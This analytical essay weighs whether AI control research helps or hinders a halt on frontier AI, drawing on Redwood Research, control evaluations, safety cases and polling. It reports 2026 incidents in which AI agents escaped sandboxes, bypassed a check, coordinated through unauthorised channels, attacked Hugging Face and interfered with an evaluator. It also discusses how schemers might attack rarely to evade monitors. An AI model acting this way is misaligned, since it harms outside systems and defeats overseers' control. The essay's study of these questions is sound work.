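A halt could also make the first premise false. If someone might talk the climber down, chalk that keeps her on the rock for another hour could save her, provided she doesn't use the hour to climb higher. The paper mentions that people may choose not to build extremely powerful AI, but leaves this reply for others to explore. Its argument is therefore weakest for someone who expects a late halt and thinks governments could agree to one without a disaster.

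### Whether the argument applies especially to control

Cappelen and colleagues object to AI safety measures that let AI grow more powerful before it first fails. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking front doors, because those precautions don't help scalpels or burglars become more dangerous. An alignment method that works on present models but fails on stronger ones would also delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. Nielsen has a similar complaint about alignment work.

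Kulveit thinks the choice of safety method matters because some methods are more likely than others to keep working as AIs improve. He exempts containment based on formal methods or theory, for example. Redwood accepts that its own approach will stop working at some level of capability, so it is easier to argue that control will eventually fail than that all alignment methods will. But Redwood wants developers to stop short of that level. The objection is strongest if developers continue past it, and much weaker if they use the time to arrange a halt.

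Partial alignment could be worse than control in one respect. A method that makes a model behave well until it is powerful enough to rebel successfully gives engineers nothing to catch, whereas a controlled schemer might still make attempts that they can record. In a 2026 discussion about training AIs to avoid risks, published by the research organisation Forethought, a reader asked whether such AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them, leaving no warning shots. One reply was that an AI could instead reveal compelling evidence of its own misalignment, or another AI's, in exchange for payment. That would have much the same effect as a warning shot without hurting anyone. Like Greenblatt's case for control, the reply assumes that people will act on evidence without first seeing damage.

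### Letting preventable harm occur

One commenter told Kulveit that it seemed "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. The commenter accepted that preventing a catastrophe could be wrong if it made extinction more likely, but distrusted plans that depend on predicting other people's mistakes, partly because such plans make it easy to deceive oneself.

Kulveit replied that he wasn't asking anyone to cause incidents. He compared control to a dam that can hold back the floods that come every one, five or ten years but not the larger flood that comes every fifty, which might even burst it. The dam makes people feel safe, so they build closer to the river, and the large flood then does more damage. The commenter answered that houses already stand by the river, and that Kulveit would leave them unprotected because he expected other people to build there later.

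A commenter also asked whether Kulveit would want companies to let anyone download AIs capable of automating research. This would produce many more visible disasters than leaving out control. The commenter thought it would kill a great many people and make a slowdown impractical, since everyone would already have the technology. Kulveit could answer that an incident is useful only while people can still stop what caused it. He would then need to say how much harm he is willing to accept, and how anyone could be confident that the harm would stay within that limit.

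Cappelen and colleagues treat the moral premise of their argument as hard to deny, but their example makes it seem easier to accept than it is. In the example, the climber who is refused chalk and breaks her bones is the same person the refusal might save. People killed in an early AI disaster would have died for the benefit of others, without agreeing to it. Under the paper's definition of failure, even the milder disaster kills 10,000 people.

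Several people who want incidents to change policy refuse to make that trade. Elmore says she will never hope for a disaster, because disasters are what she is trying to prevent. *The control paradox* (2026), written after that summer's agent incidents, argues that disasters are inevitable and that earlier ones would be less severe, yet calls it immoral to advocate lower standards of control. It asks campaigners to talk less about containment and more about misalignment and openness inside the companies. But it also says it would be better for a company to release a dangerous, misaligned model than to use it internally to speed up research. This is hard to reconcile with its opposition to lower standards, since a release would expose the public to much of the harm those standards are meant to prevent.

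The objection is strongest against a company that knows of an effective safeguard and leaves it out so that the public will see the result. That company would share responsibility for the deaths. The objection is weaker against a researcher choosing a field, because nobody has a duty to work on control in particular, and it is reasonable to avoid a field that seems likely to do harm in the long run. Kulveit's argument could justify that choice, but not the removal of safeguards that already protect people.

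Pressing for mandatory reporting is a less harmful way for campaigners to get the evidence they want. Reports of failed attempts would help the case for a halt only if governments took them as a sign of danger rather than as proof that the safeguards work.

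## Whether control findings can serve as evidence for a halt

Governments' reaction to a control team's report would depend partly on what the team found. The team might have caught a model in ordinary use trying to subvert its safeguards, or its red team might have beaten the safeguards in a test. Or the developer might have failed to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a deployment is acceptably safe. These findings prove different things, and a sceptic would answer each differently.

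### Catching an attempt in use

In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris distinguishes two ways a scheming model could give itself away. It might attack, which means taking a single action that investigators can recognise as an attempt to cause an unacceptable outcome, such as running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company. Or it might sabotage work in small steps, for instance by repeatedly slanting research results, so that only the pattern is suspicious. Attacks make much better evidence. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that a whole safety team examining an attack should easily see that it could not have been an accident.

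An attack by a model is strong evidence about every copy of that model, and justifies at least a pause in the company's use of it. It is weaker evidence about other companies' models. Anyone using one attack to argue for a halt would have to argue that the cause is common to the industry, on the grounds that developers train their models in similar ways and don't know which part of the training produces schemers. Shlegeris's essay gives this argument some support, since it treats the discovery that similarly trained models are schemers as a reason to suspect a new model.

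A sceptic could accept that the model did something dangerous but deny that it was seeking power. Models already misbehave in ways that don't require a hidden plan. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AIs working on very difficult tasks for long periods quite often cheat and don't make this clear in the work they submit. A model that breaks through a security barrier might be doing the same thing on a larger scale, and the developer could then try to train it to stop. This objection gets weaker each time the developer tries and fails, because people would have good reason to stop using a system that keeps breaking out, whatever its motive.

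The sceptic could also say that the problem is fixable, and Redwood's analysis partly supports this. Shlegeris thinks a developer might well feel safer after catching an escape attempt than it did before. It already suspected the model, it has now seen the attempt fail, and it can use the example to catch the next one. He guesses that continuing to use the model would add only one to five times the risk the company had already run, and that 10 to 1,000 caught attempts would probably be enough to deal with most of the danger from further attempts. Nobody has tested these guesses on a real schemer. They also concern attacks, not gradual sabotage, and Shlegeris notes that training a model on its own attempts might teach it to attack more sneakily. But if he is right, catching an escape attempt, the most dramatic evidence of misalignment, would also make it easier for the developer to keep using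 the model.

### Beating the safeguards in a test

Because a control evaluation assumes that the model is scheming, a bad result is no evidence of what the model wants. The overall risk is

risk = P(scheming) × P(attack succeeds, if scheming)

Suppose the red team's best attack succeeds 40% of the time. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is scheming would put the risk of a successful attack at 12%. Someone who puts the chance of scheming at 0.1% would get 0.04%, and would see little reason to halt development.

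A bad result in a control test reveals a weakness that the team can fix and test again, so the natural response is better safeguards. It would also make sense for the company to pause until the new safeguards pass. One bad result is poor evidence for a halt, but a series of them at several companies, despite repeated fixes, would be much better evidence because it would suggest that the models were becoming too capable for the people and weaker AIs that check them. Redwood expects control to fail at that point, so governments could use such a series to recognize when a late halt had become urgent. It would be of little use to campaigners who want to stop development before such models exist.

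Sceptics might dismiss the result as an artefact of the test, with some justification. Redwood Research wants the red team to have advantages that the model lacks, so that a good result means more, but this also makes a bad result less alarming than it looks. The red team can think for as long as it likes, knows more about the safeguards, and can try again after failing, whereas a failed attempt may expose the model.

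The artefact objection is more serious for tests that put a model in a strange situation to see whether it misbehaves. For example, a developer might lead a model to believe that nobody is monitoring it, then watch it immediately try to escape. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reviewed the evidence for scheming and argued that many of the methods used to get it were not rigorous enough to support strong claims. Greenblatt, though much more worried about scheming, warns in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that someone who searches hard enough might be able to make any model look misaligned. Testers who want outsiders to take such a finding seriously should therefore report how much searching it took.

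### Failing to make a safety case

Shlegeris sketches what a regulator might ask for. The developer would describe how it planned to use a model and protect itself, claim that the deployment's total risk of catastrophe was below some figure such as 2%, and give its evidence. A developer that can't do this has failed to show that the model is safe, but that doesn't show the model is dangerous. If the law puts the burden of proof on the developer by requiring a safety case, the failure stops the deployment. Otherwise, the company can go ahead, as OpenAI did with Astra after inconclusive tests.

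Yet a missing safety case could support a halt better than a caught attack, because every developer may face the same obstacle. According to an analysis by Redwood Research, an argument for low risk would ideally show that a model lacks the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Developers learn about motive partly from tests before release, but those tests are unreliable if the model is capable enough to evade them or if training has hidden the bad behaviour without removing it. Developers could then argue only that the model lacks means and opportunity. Control provides that argument, but it also fails once models are powerful enough. If no developer could make a safety case for models above a certain level of capability, a rule requiring one would amount to a halt at that level.

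A sceptic would answer that this requires a proof that a young science can't yet provide, and that the remedy is better testing. That objection has some force against people who demand certainty, but less against Shlegeris's version, which allows a 2% risk of catastrophe. When Redwood began its control research in mid-2023, Shlegeris recalls, AI companies were "semi-seriously" discussing a requirement for externally reviewed safety arguments. He no longer expects much from such safety cases, and thinks companies that deploy catastrophically dangerous AI are now less likely to produce reliable ones.

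### Why a good result is ambiguous

Good results can be disputed too. Redwood warns that a measured risk below 1% with a scheming model may really be 5% to 20%, which could make a large difference to a safety case. In his interview, Shlegeris imagined a developer that already put the chance of misalignment at 30%. Taken at face value, a result below 1% would bring that developer's overall risk below 0.3%, well inside the 2% limit. With Redwood's correction, the risk would be 1.5% to 6%, or up to three times the limit. These figures come from separate discussions and are combined here only as an illustration. From the same test, a company could quote a risk below 0.3% and a halt campaigner a risk of 6%.

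The correction is a judgement that nobody can check without a scheming model whose real success rate they know. Regulators who ignore it may approve dangerous deployments, but if they apply it in full, a developer that honestly measured less than 1% could still fail. Better safeguards might not help that developer unless it could also show that its evaluation was sound.

This problem is worse in ordinary safety testing. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist describes reading the Claude 4 Opus system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, and repeatedly wondering whether a deceptive model would have produced the same observations. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but said that little of that doubt came from the card's evidence. Control evaluations are less vulnerable to deception because the red team supplies the hostile intent, and the model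 can mislead the team only by hiding what it can do.

A long period without incidents is also ambiguous, because the model might have no wish to attack or might be waiting. Shlegeris thinks a schemer might attack only very rarely, partly because frequent attacks would make scheming much easier for developers to remove.

### From finding to halt

A real attack by an AI would lead to a halt only if someone detected it, interpreted it correctly and disclosed it, and if outsiders believed the report and governments acted on it. Control researchers mostly work on detection, which is difficult. Shlegeris imagines a company running 100,000 fast AI agents, where people might be able to examine one action in a thousand. Automatic measures would discard many suspicious actions without anyone investigating them, so the company would often stop an attack without knowing it had happened.

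Such measures can still produce evidence eventually. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 9% chance of alerting people and a 90% chance of failing unnoticed. If the model keeps trying, there is a 90% chance that people catch it before it succeeds. But it would take ten attacks on average for either to happen, so a model that attacks once a year could leave the company without evidence for a decade.

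Researchers may one day be able to read signs of deception directly from a model's internal workings. Greenblatt doubts that this would persuade the relevant people to take strong action, even if the method had excellent scientific support. He thinks the evidence has to rest on behaviour that many people can understand, and that even this may not be enough. Readings of a model's internals could still help investigators find or explain such behaviour.

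Control can supply evidence for a halt only for a limited time. Greenblatt points out that once humans can't understand why an action is harmful, even with AI help, a misaligned AI can do harm without leaving evidence that would convince anyone. Control would fail for much the same reason, probably at about the same time, so governments that wait for proof would need to get it before then.

The company would also have to disclose what it found, and Kulveit expects a vague statement at best. Shlegeris recommends that a company that finds one of its production models scheming say so publicly and stop almost all use of models that are at least as capable. The pause would last until an independent group of AI safety experts judges that deploying such a model is the company's best way to reduce risk. He calls this the bare minimum for a reasonable company, but guesses that companies that keep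 using models they know are scheming won't do it.

### Why outsiders might not believe it

Redwood Research originally expected that catching an AI in the act would make a shutdown far more likely, and its *Catching AIs red-handed* suggests that it might also make international cooperation or strong domestic policy more likely. Buck Shlegeris has since become one of the main people to doubt this. In Consistently Candid's *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*, he discussed why nobody should be confident that seeing an escape attempt would persuade companies to stop using a dangerous model.

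One of his reasons is that people who were very sceptical before the incident will probably stay fairly sceptical. They can say that AIs do strange things sometimes, that the developer was incompetent, or that pausing is too risky. Bayes' rule shows how far apart reasonable people might remain. If an incident is 100 times as likely when the model is scheming as when it isn't, someone who began 30% sure that it was scheming would become 98% sure, while someone who began at 0.1% would reach only 9%. A second, equally strong incident would take the more sceptical person to 91%, but only if they didn't think the same harmless quirk had caused both. Similar findings from several developers, with differently trained models, would therefore be far more persuasive than many findings from one developer.

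Shlegeris also expects rivals to question the evidence. If an AI company told a rival that its own model had tried to escape, the rival could claim that the company had rigged the training to cause this. The company might have wanted regulators to restrict everyone while it caught up, or a worried employee might have acted alone. He says such rigging would be very easy to do and basically impossible to disprove.

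That suspicion would weaken even a perfectly clear recording. If a sceptic thinks there is a one-in-20 chance that someone would stage such an incident with a harmless model, the incident can be at most 20 times as likely with a schemer as without one. The person who began at one in a thousand would then end at 2% instead of 9%. Independent investigators with access to the model could help by rerunning it in the same situation to check that the behaviour recurs. To rule out rigging, they would also need the training records. A law that gave inspectors access to the model and these records would make control findings much better evidence, and control researchers and halt campaigners could each support it.

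### Why companies and governments might not act

Even a company that believes the evidence may keep using the model. Its competitors might be more careless, it might see no prospect of an international agreement, or other AIs might already have escaped. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that in such a situation it would be dangerous for one developer to stop. In his later essay, he argues that a responsible company could even be justified in using a known schemer, but only in desperate circumstances and if the work would greatly reduce the danger from other AIs.

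He adds that the discovery may change the company's own view less than people expect. A developer that already put the chance of misalignment at 30% would only roughly triple its estimate by raising it to 100%. If it was willing to use the model at 30%, it had presumably accepted much of the danger already. Someone who had dismissed the risk would have to reconsider far more, but is also the most likely to explain the incident away.

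These doubts are compatible with Redwood's original claim, since catching a model scheming could make a shutdown far more likely but still unlikely, for example by raising its chance from 1% to 10%. But the doubts change what control research is for. Shlegeris concludes that if companies will keep using models they know are scheming, methods that only reveal scheming are worth less than he had thought, and methods that make schemers safer to use are worth somewhat more. That would worry halt advocates, because control would then serve mainly to keep development going.

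Their own work could change this. The table below uses invented probabilities to show the chance that a single attempt leads to a halt. It assumes an 80% chance that the company interprets a detected attempt correctly, a 50% chance that it then discloses the attempt, and a 50% chance that outsiders believe it.

| | Governments act 20% of the time if convinced | Governments act 60% of the time if convinced |
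|---|---|---|
| Company detects half of attempts | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Company detects 90% of attempts | 3.6% | 10.8% |

Better detection adds 1.6 percentage points if governments rarely act, and 4.8 if campaigners have made them three times as willing to act. Campaigning also has more effect when detection is good. In this respect control research and advocacy for a halt help each other, provided that control research doesn't also make governments less willing to act.

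### What surveys show about public opinion

No published experiment seems to have tested whether evidence of AI misbehaviour changes support for a halt. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning people to hear about a caught escape attempt, a failed test or a missing safety case, then asking whether they want a halt, a company pause or better safeguards. The existing evidence comes from ordinary polls, which asked different questions at different times.

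Support for a pause was already high before the agent incidents of summer 2026. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that, of 1,509 American adults surveyed in July and August 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed one. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe.

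The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules at all. Control requirements would fit that preference better than a halt would.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September, after the incidents, found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The rise is weak evidence that the incidents changed opinion, because a three-point change could easily be chance with samples of this size, and 69% of respondents had also followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.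 In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

An AP-NORC poll found that by October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought development was too fast, so the same control finding might affect the two parties' politicians quite differently.

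Opinions expressed in a poll also don't readily become political pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warning people directly about AI's most severe risks will not build the civil society movement that is needed. A documented escape attempt at a named company is more concrete than a warning about extinction and might mobilize more people, but it is more remote from most people's lives than losing a job.

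If two-thirds of Americans were willing to accept a pause in 2025 and no pause followed, public disbelief was probably not the main obstacle. A control finding might then do more by convincing officials, who can ask for the records and question the engineers, than by convincing the public. The polls cover only the general public and likely voters, so they don't measure how officials would respond.

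## How companies and governments responded to the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that work on a task by themselves for hours or days) repeatedly broke out of the environments their developers had put them in. OpenAI caught one agent early and dealt with it privately, while others reached strangers' computers before anyone stopped them. Comparing the responses gives a rough first test of the predictions that control prevents the incidents that would prompt a halt and that control findings can persuade people to support one.

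### The main incidents

OpenAI found the mildest of these incidents itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a mathematical conjecture. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal test, it posted its results to a public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although its instructions were to post only to Slack. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and openly wrote that it was getting around the check that had stopped it. OpenAI suspended the model, added safeguards and restored limited access. It told the public on 20 July, several weeks after restoring access.

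The GitHub post did no evident harm. It was an entry in a public contest, and other entrants borrowed the method before OpenAI withdrew it.

A much more serious incident had already happened by then. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, and it attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

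OpenAI had a chance to stop the attack on Hugging Face earlier. Its 26 August technical report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records of the attack: Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

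On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

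| Incident | Who found or reported it | Did it reach outside systems? | Time until disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | OpenAI | Barely: one post on a public page | Several weeks after OpenAI restored access | OpenAI suspended the model, then restored limited access with new monitoring |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Yes: Hugging Face and other organisations | Days for Hugging Face, and five more for OpenAI to name its models | Outside investigation, and a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training |
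| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Yes: three organisations | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic stopped some tests and training for several weeks |
| OpenAI's research model in September | OpenAI | Slightly: limited internet access | About five days | 11-day pause in training the most capable models |

The table lists only the best-known cases. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of those incidents never became news, so the table probably overrepresents incidents that were dramatic or that a victim made public.

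### What ended the pauses

Before letting people use the long-horizon model again, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. OpenAI then put the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

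Better monitoring was therefore a condition for resuming, although improved alignment was part of the case too. The evidence that the monitoring worked is fairly weak. OpenAI designed the changes around past failures and then tested them on past failures, so the results are little guide to how well the changes would catch new ones. OpenAI also admits that the model would not necessarily attempt the same thing twice. In one case that OpenAI counted as minor, the model, without good reason, connected to other machines in its user's name and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. An outside reviewer might have rated this as more serious.

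After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused more broadly in September, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It also moved training into environments without internet access, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

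The September pause ended once OpenAI was satisfied with its control measures. The published terms cover what the models could reach and whether anyone would notice, with little on why a model had tried to get out. The company said its tests had found no way for agents to easily reach the internet while hiding from the monitors, though one could still exist.

Nobody outside the company had to agree that the terms were met. On 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents avoid monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

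The September pause gives some support to the view that control makes continued development look acceptable, since better control let OpenAI continue. But OpenAI's own staff and agents did the repairs in 11 days, so it is hard to blame outside researchers for how short the pause was.

### From preparing to slow down to slowing down

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July asked only for the means to slow down. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, a signatory at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier company staff. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

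Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. AI was getting better at building more advanced AI, which could take progress beyond what people can understand, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown severe misalignment. He wanted each frontier company to give independent evaluators ongoing access, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked development. He also wanted democratic governments to seek cooperation with authoritarian ones, though he recognised that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments kept their promises.

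Anthropic adopted only the first of these measures on its own. Altman said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that most worries control researchers, because companies would still use their most capable models internally to speed up research.

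OpenAI soon did something like what Musk described. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company making a costly decision because of an internal finding, although the model had not harmed anyone outside the company. By contrast, OpenAI had released the earlier Astra model after inconclusive tests. Shelving a release keeps customers from using a model but doesn't stop the company from building the next one, so it is not a halt.

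Anthropic made its main concession on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

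He called a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had also moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. But smaller experiments continued during the delay, and Amodei said they would make up for part of the lost time.

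METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If this pace continued for a year, except for a six-week delay that stopped all progress, Anthropic would make 46 weeks of progress at double speed, or nearly 1.8 times as much as in the year before. The delay would therefore remove less than a quarter of the extra progress gained from the faster pace.

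Outsiders also cannot verify the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training start. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. It adds that Anthropic released several new models between September and November, so the delay did not interrupt what the company was selling.

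Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Safety and alignment research are exempt, so controlled AIs can start on safety work before capabilities work. Control researchers would want that order, but the company decides for itself which research counts as safety and which as capabilities.

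### Whether harm to outsiders drew a stronger response

The Hugging Face attack had much wider effects than the misbehaviour of the long-horizon model. A victim went to law enforcement, outside investigators examined OpenAI's records, and the head of a rival company cited the attack as a reason for the industry to slow down. The attack also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher whose dire warnings about AI caught lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had already ended the suspension when it disclosed its trouble with the long-horizon model, so there was nothing left for the public to demand.

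That disclosure is a good test of Kulveit's prediction that a company that caught its AI misbehaving would issue a vague statement that its safeguards had worked. OpenAI was franker than he expected, describing particular failures, including one in which the model knowingly bypassed a safeguard. But it drew much the same conclusion he had predicted, writing that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a model gradually and fixing problems as they appear. A reader could easily have come away more confident in OpenAI. The next day, the company admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

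If OpenAI had acted on the warning signs in May, it might well have prevented the attack, and the public might have received another reassuring post instead. In that respect, the attack supports Kulveit's argument more than Greenblatt's. Greenblatt had doubted that there would be many incidents serious enough to alarm people but far short of a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face was one. But it does not seem to have been an attempt to gain power. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass a test, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought they weren't "trying to break things". Greenblatt was mainly concerned about competent schemers that hide their sabotage, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about those.

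The two OpenAI incidents differed in scale as well as in whether outsiders were affected. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, whereas the earlier failures involved a single model. The scale of the attack presumably explains part of the stronger response, and people might have reacted strongly to so many agents working together even if OpenAI had stopped the attack at the last moment and said so.

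OpenAI's later conduct supports the same conclusion. OpenAI contained the September model, which had barely reached the outside world, yet it stopped training all its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests alone. Its staff may have taken both findings more seriously because they had seen what happened in July. If so, a public incident can make later findings from control work more persuasive, which fits Elmore's view that a warning works on people who are ready to understand it. In that case, the September response also can't show how OpenAI would have treated the same finding without the July incident.

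Rapid progress in AI also makes the comparison harder. Amodei said he was concerned partly because AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, when the incidents also occurred. Faster progress could have produced both the incidents and the calls to slow down. Anthropic's breaches add to the doubt because they reached three organisations, yet the company responded with a partial stop lasting several weeks and said that its later, longer delay had nothing to do with any incident. There are four main cases, from two companies that supplied many of the facts themselves. These cases seem to show, at most, that public harm drew more attention from outsiders. It is much less clear whether public harm made the companies stop for longer.

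### Whether outside investigators made the evidence more persuasive

Redwood Research and METR contributed expertise in AI control to the Hugging Face investigation. In February and March 2026, METR had already examined how agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might misbehave. For that work it had access to the companies' most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

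The investigators changed what people knew about the attack. In July, OpenAI had said that the models were trying to solve a test and had no malicious intent, which made them sound like a tool that had gone too far. In August, METR revealed that hundreds of agents had cooperated through unauthorised channels. Seventeen days later, Amodei wrote about a swarm that had attacked systems it had not been told to target and had tried to interfere with the system evaluating it. If the explanation had come only from OpenAI, rivals could more easily have dismissed it as an excuse, and sceptics as advertising.

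This is only suggestive, because Amodei may have been convinced already. OpenAI also decided what the investigators saw and could remove material from their report. One critic argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since a company that disliked the findings could refuse access next time.

That concern grew in early October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the three had broken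 clear rules on handling sensitive information and denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. The company also said it still planned to bring in outside evaluators.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the firings. Either way, as the three warned in an open letter, employees who see colleagues fired after working closely with outside investigators may become more careful about what they share. The argument that control produces evidence for a halt requires engineers who see an attack to tell legislators about it, and for that they need more protection than their employer's goodwill. The arrangement had not collapsed, since METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses two weeks after the firings became public. But by then OpenAI had been training its frontier models again for three weeks.

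### Whether any government moved towards a halt

No government imposed a halt or a binding slowdown. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. In November, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that the US and Chinese governments were still refusing to slow AI through regulation.

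On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It resembles what halt campaigners fear, because the government had just seen agents escape and asked companies to manage the problem themselves. But Trump already opposed slowing AI because of competition with China, so the accord probably did not prevent a halt.

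Individual legislators went much further. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by early September, members of both the American and British legislatures had bills to ban superintelligent AI. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department of AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Companies developing advanced AI would have to suspend that work until regulators had set safety requirements, and executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

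His bill combines a conditional halt on advanced AI with a permanent one on superintelligence. It is closer than the accord to what MIRI wants, though it would bind only one country. Its supporters did not accept Amodei's slower pace as a substitute. After his November essay, Greg Casar, the ban's sponsor in the House of Representatives, replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In October, more than two dozen researchers had suggested a stricter measure, under which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and, for perhaps ten years, make only chips that run existing ones.

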